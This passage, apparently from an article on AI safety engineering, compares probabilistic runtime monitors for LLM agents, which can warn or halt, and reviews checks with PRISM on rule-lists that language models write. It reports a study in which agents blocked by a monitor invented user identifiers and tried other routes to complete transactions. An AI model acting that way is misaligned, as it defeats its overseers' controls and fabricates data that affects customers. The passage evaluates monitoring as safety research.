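Warnings reduced the agent's unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of its original task completion. Halting the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. In every 100 tasks, halting prevented 38 unsafe runs and 49 task completions. Warnings look like the better compromise, although one run in seven was still unsafe with them, about 14 times the rate that a bound of 0.01 would allow.

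The same monitor also ran on a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance. The shortest warning was less than the tenth of a second that the monitor needs for its calculation. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raised an alarm in 75% of the safe test drives. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe drive, so an alarm could not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

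ProbGuard comes with a statistical guarantee: given enough recordings, the computed probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. An error of 0.1 is already too large for checking a bound of 0.01. The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a language-model agent may not satisfy:

- **Enough data.** The household models need between 530 and 100,000 recordings each. The tests used 30.
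- **The right facts.** The agent's next step may depend only on the listed facts, not on anything else that has happened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a badly chosen list, which is the mistake that the corridor model made by leaving out headphones.
- **Unchanged behaviour.** The recordings come from before deployment, and the monitor does not update them. An agent that has just received a warning may behave differently from any agent in the recordings.

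The last assumption is a serious weakness, judging by a study described in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026). A monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled customers' transactions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one way to complete a task, the agents invented user identifiers and tried another. The study used two small open models and nobody has replicated its figures, but it shows why a model of an agent running without interruption may not describe how the agent behaves when a monitor blocks its actions.

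Probabilistic checking of these agents is still rare. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues include, only ProbGuard uses a probabilistic model. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten earlier studies that they had missed, including AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "Very Low", meaning that further studies will probably find substantially different figures.

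### Checking plans that a language model writes

Most of the uncertainty about the agent disappears if the language model writes a complete policy and a simpler program carries it out, because the engineer can then check the policy itself instead of estimating it from recordings. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a method.

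The language model writes an ordered list of rules, such as "take a move that brings you closer to the goal, unless it could slip into the path of the moving obstacle". PRISM checks the list on a few small maps. If the list fails, the language model gets a short report, similar to a counterexample, on the states from which runs most often fail. In one case, 19.3% of runs failed from a single square, where the rule allowed only a downward move that could slip into the obstacle. The language model added "not risky" to that rule, which improved behaviour on every map.

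In the main test, a robot visits three goals in order on a grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips sideways. Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of unseen random maps and 89% of maps with a regular layout, many of them much larger than the training maps. The best alternative, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, passed on 77% of the random maps and 60% of the regular ones. The reports clearly helped on the random maps, where starting again from scratch after each failure led to a pass rate of only 77%.

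No list passed on long games of Pac-Man, where the chance of a ghost catching the player could be at most 0.56. This was a hard test because, at one of the two lengths, even a perfect player's chance of being caught would have been only 0.009 below the limit.

Before each run, PRISM checks a stored list on the new map. The check takes a median of 2.7 seconds, while writing a new list takes about 13 minutes. In sequences of tasks on different maps, a stored list passed the check in roughly 85% to 95% of cases, so the system rarely had to write a new one.

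Passing this check is far from enough to justify letting the robot work among people. The robot only has to avoid the moving obstacle with probability 0.7 on the way to each goal, a figure that Arya and colleagues took from earlier work on the same benchmark. They also wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand, including the definition of "risky", and assumed the model of each map is exact.

If no list passes, the system postpones the run by default. It can also use PRISM to compute a policy for that map alone, but this doesn't work in the grid tests because PRISM can export a policy only for a single requirement, and the grid robot has several. If the robot carries urgent medicine, postponing the run can delay the delivery, so the hospital would need a porter on call.
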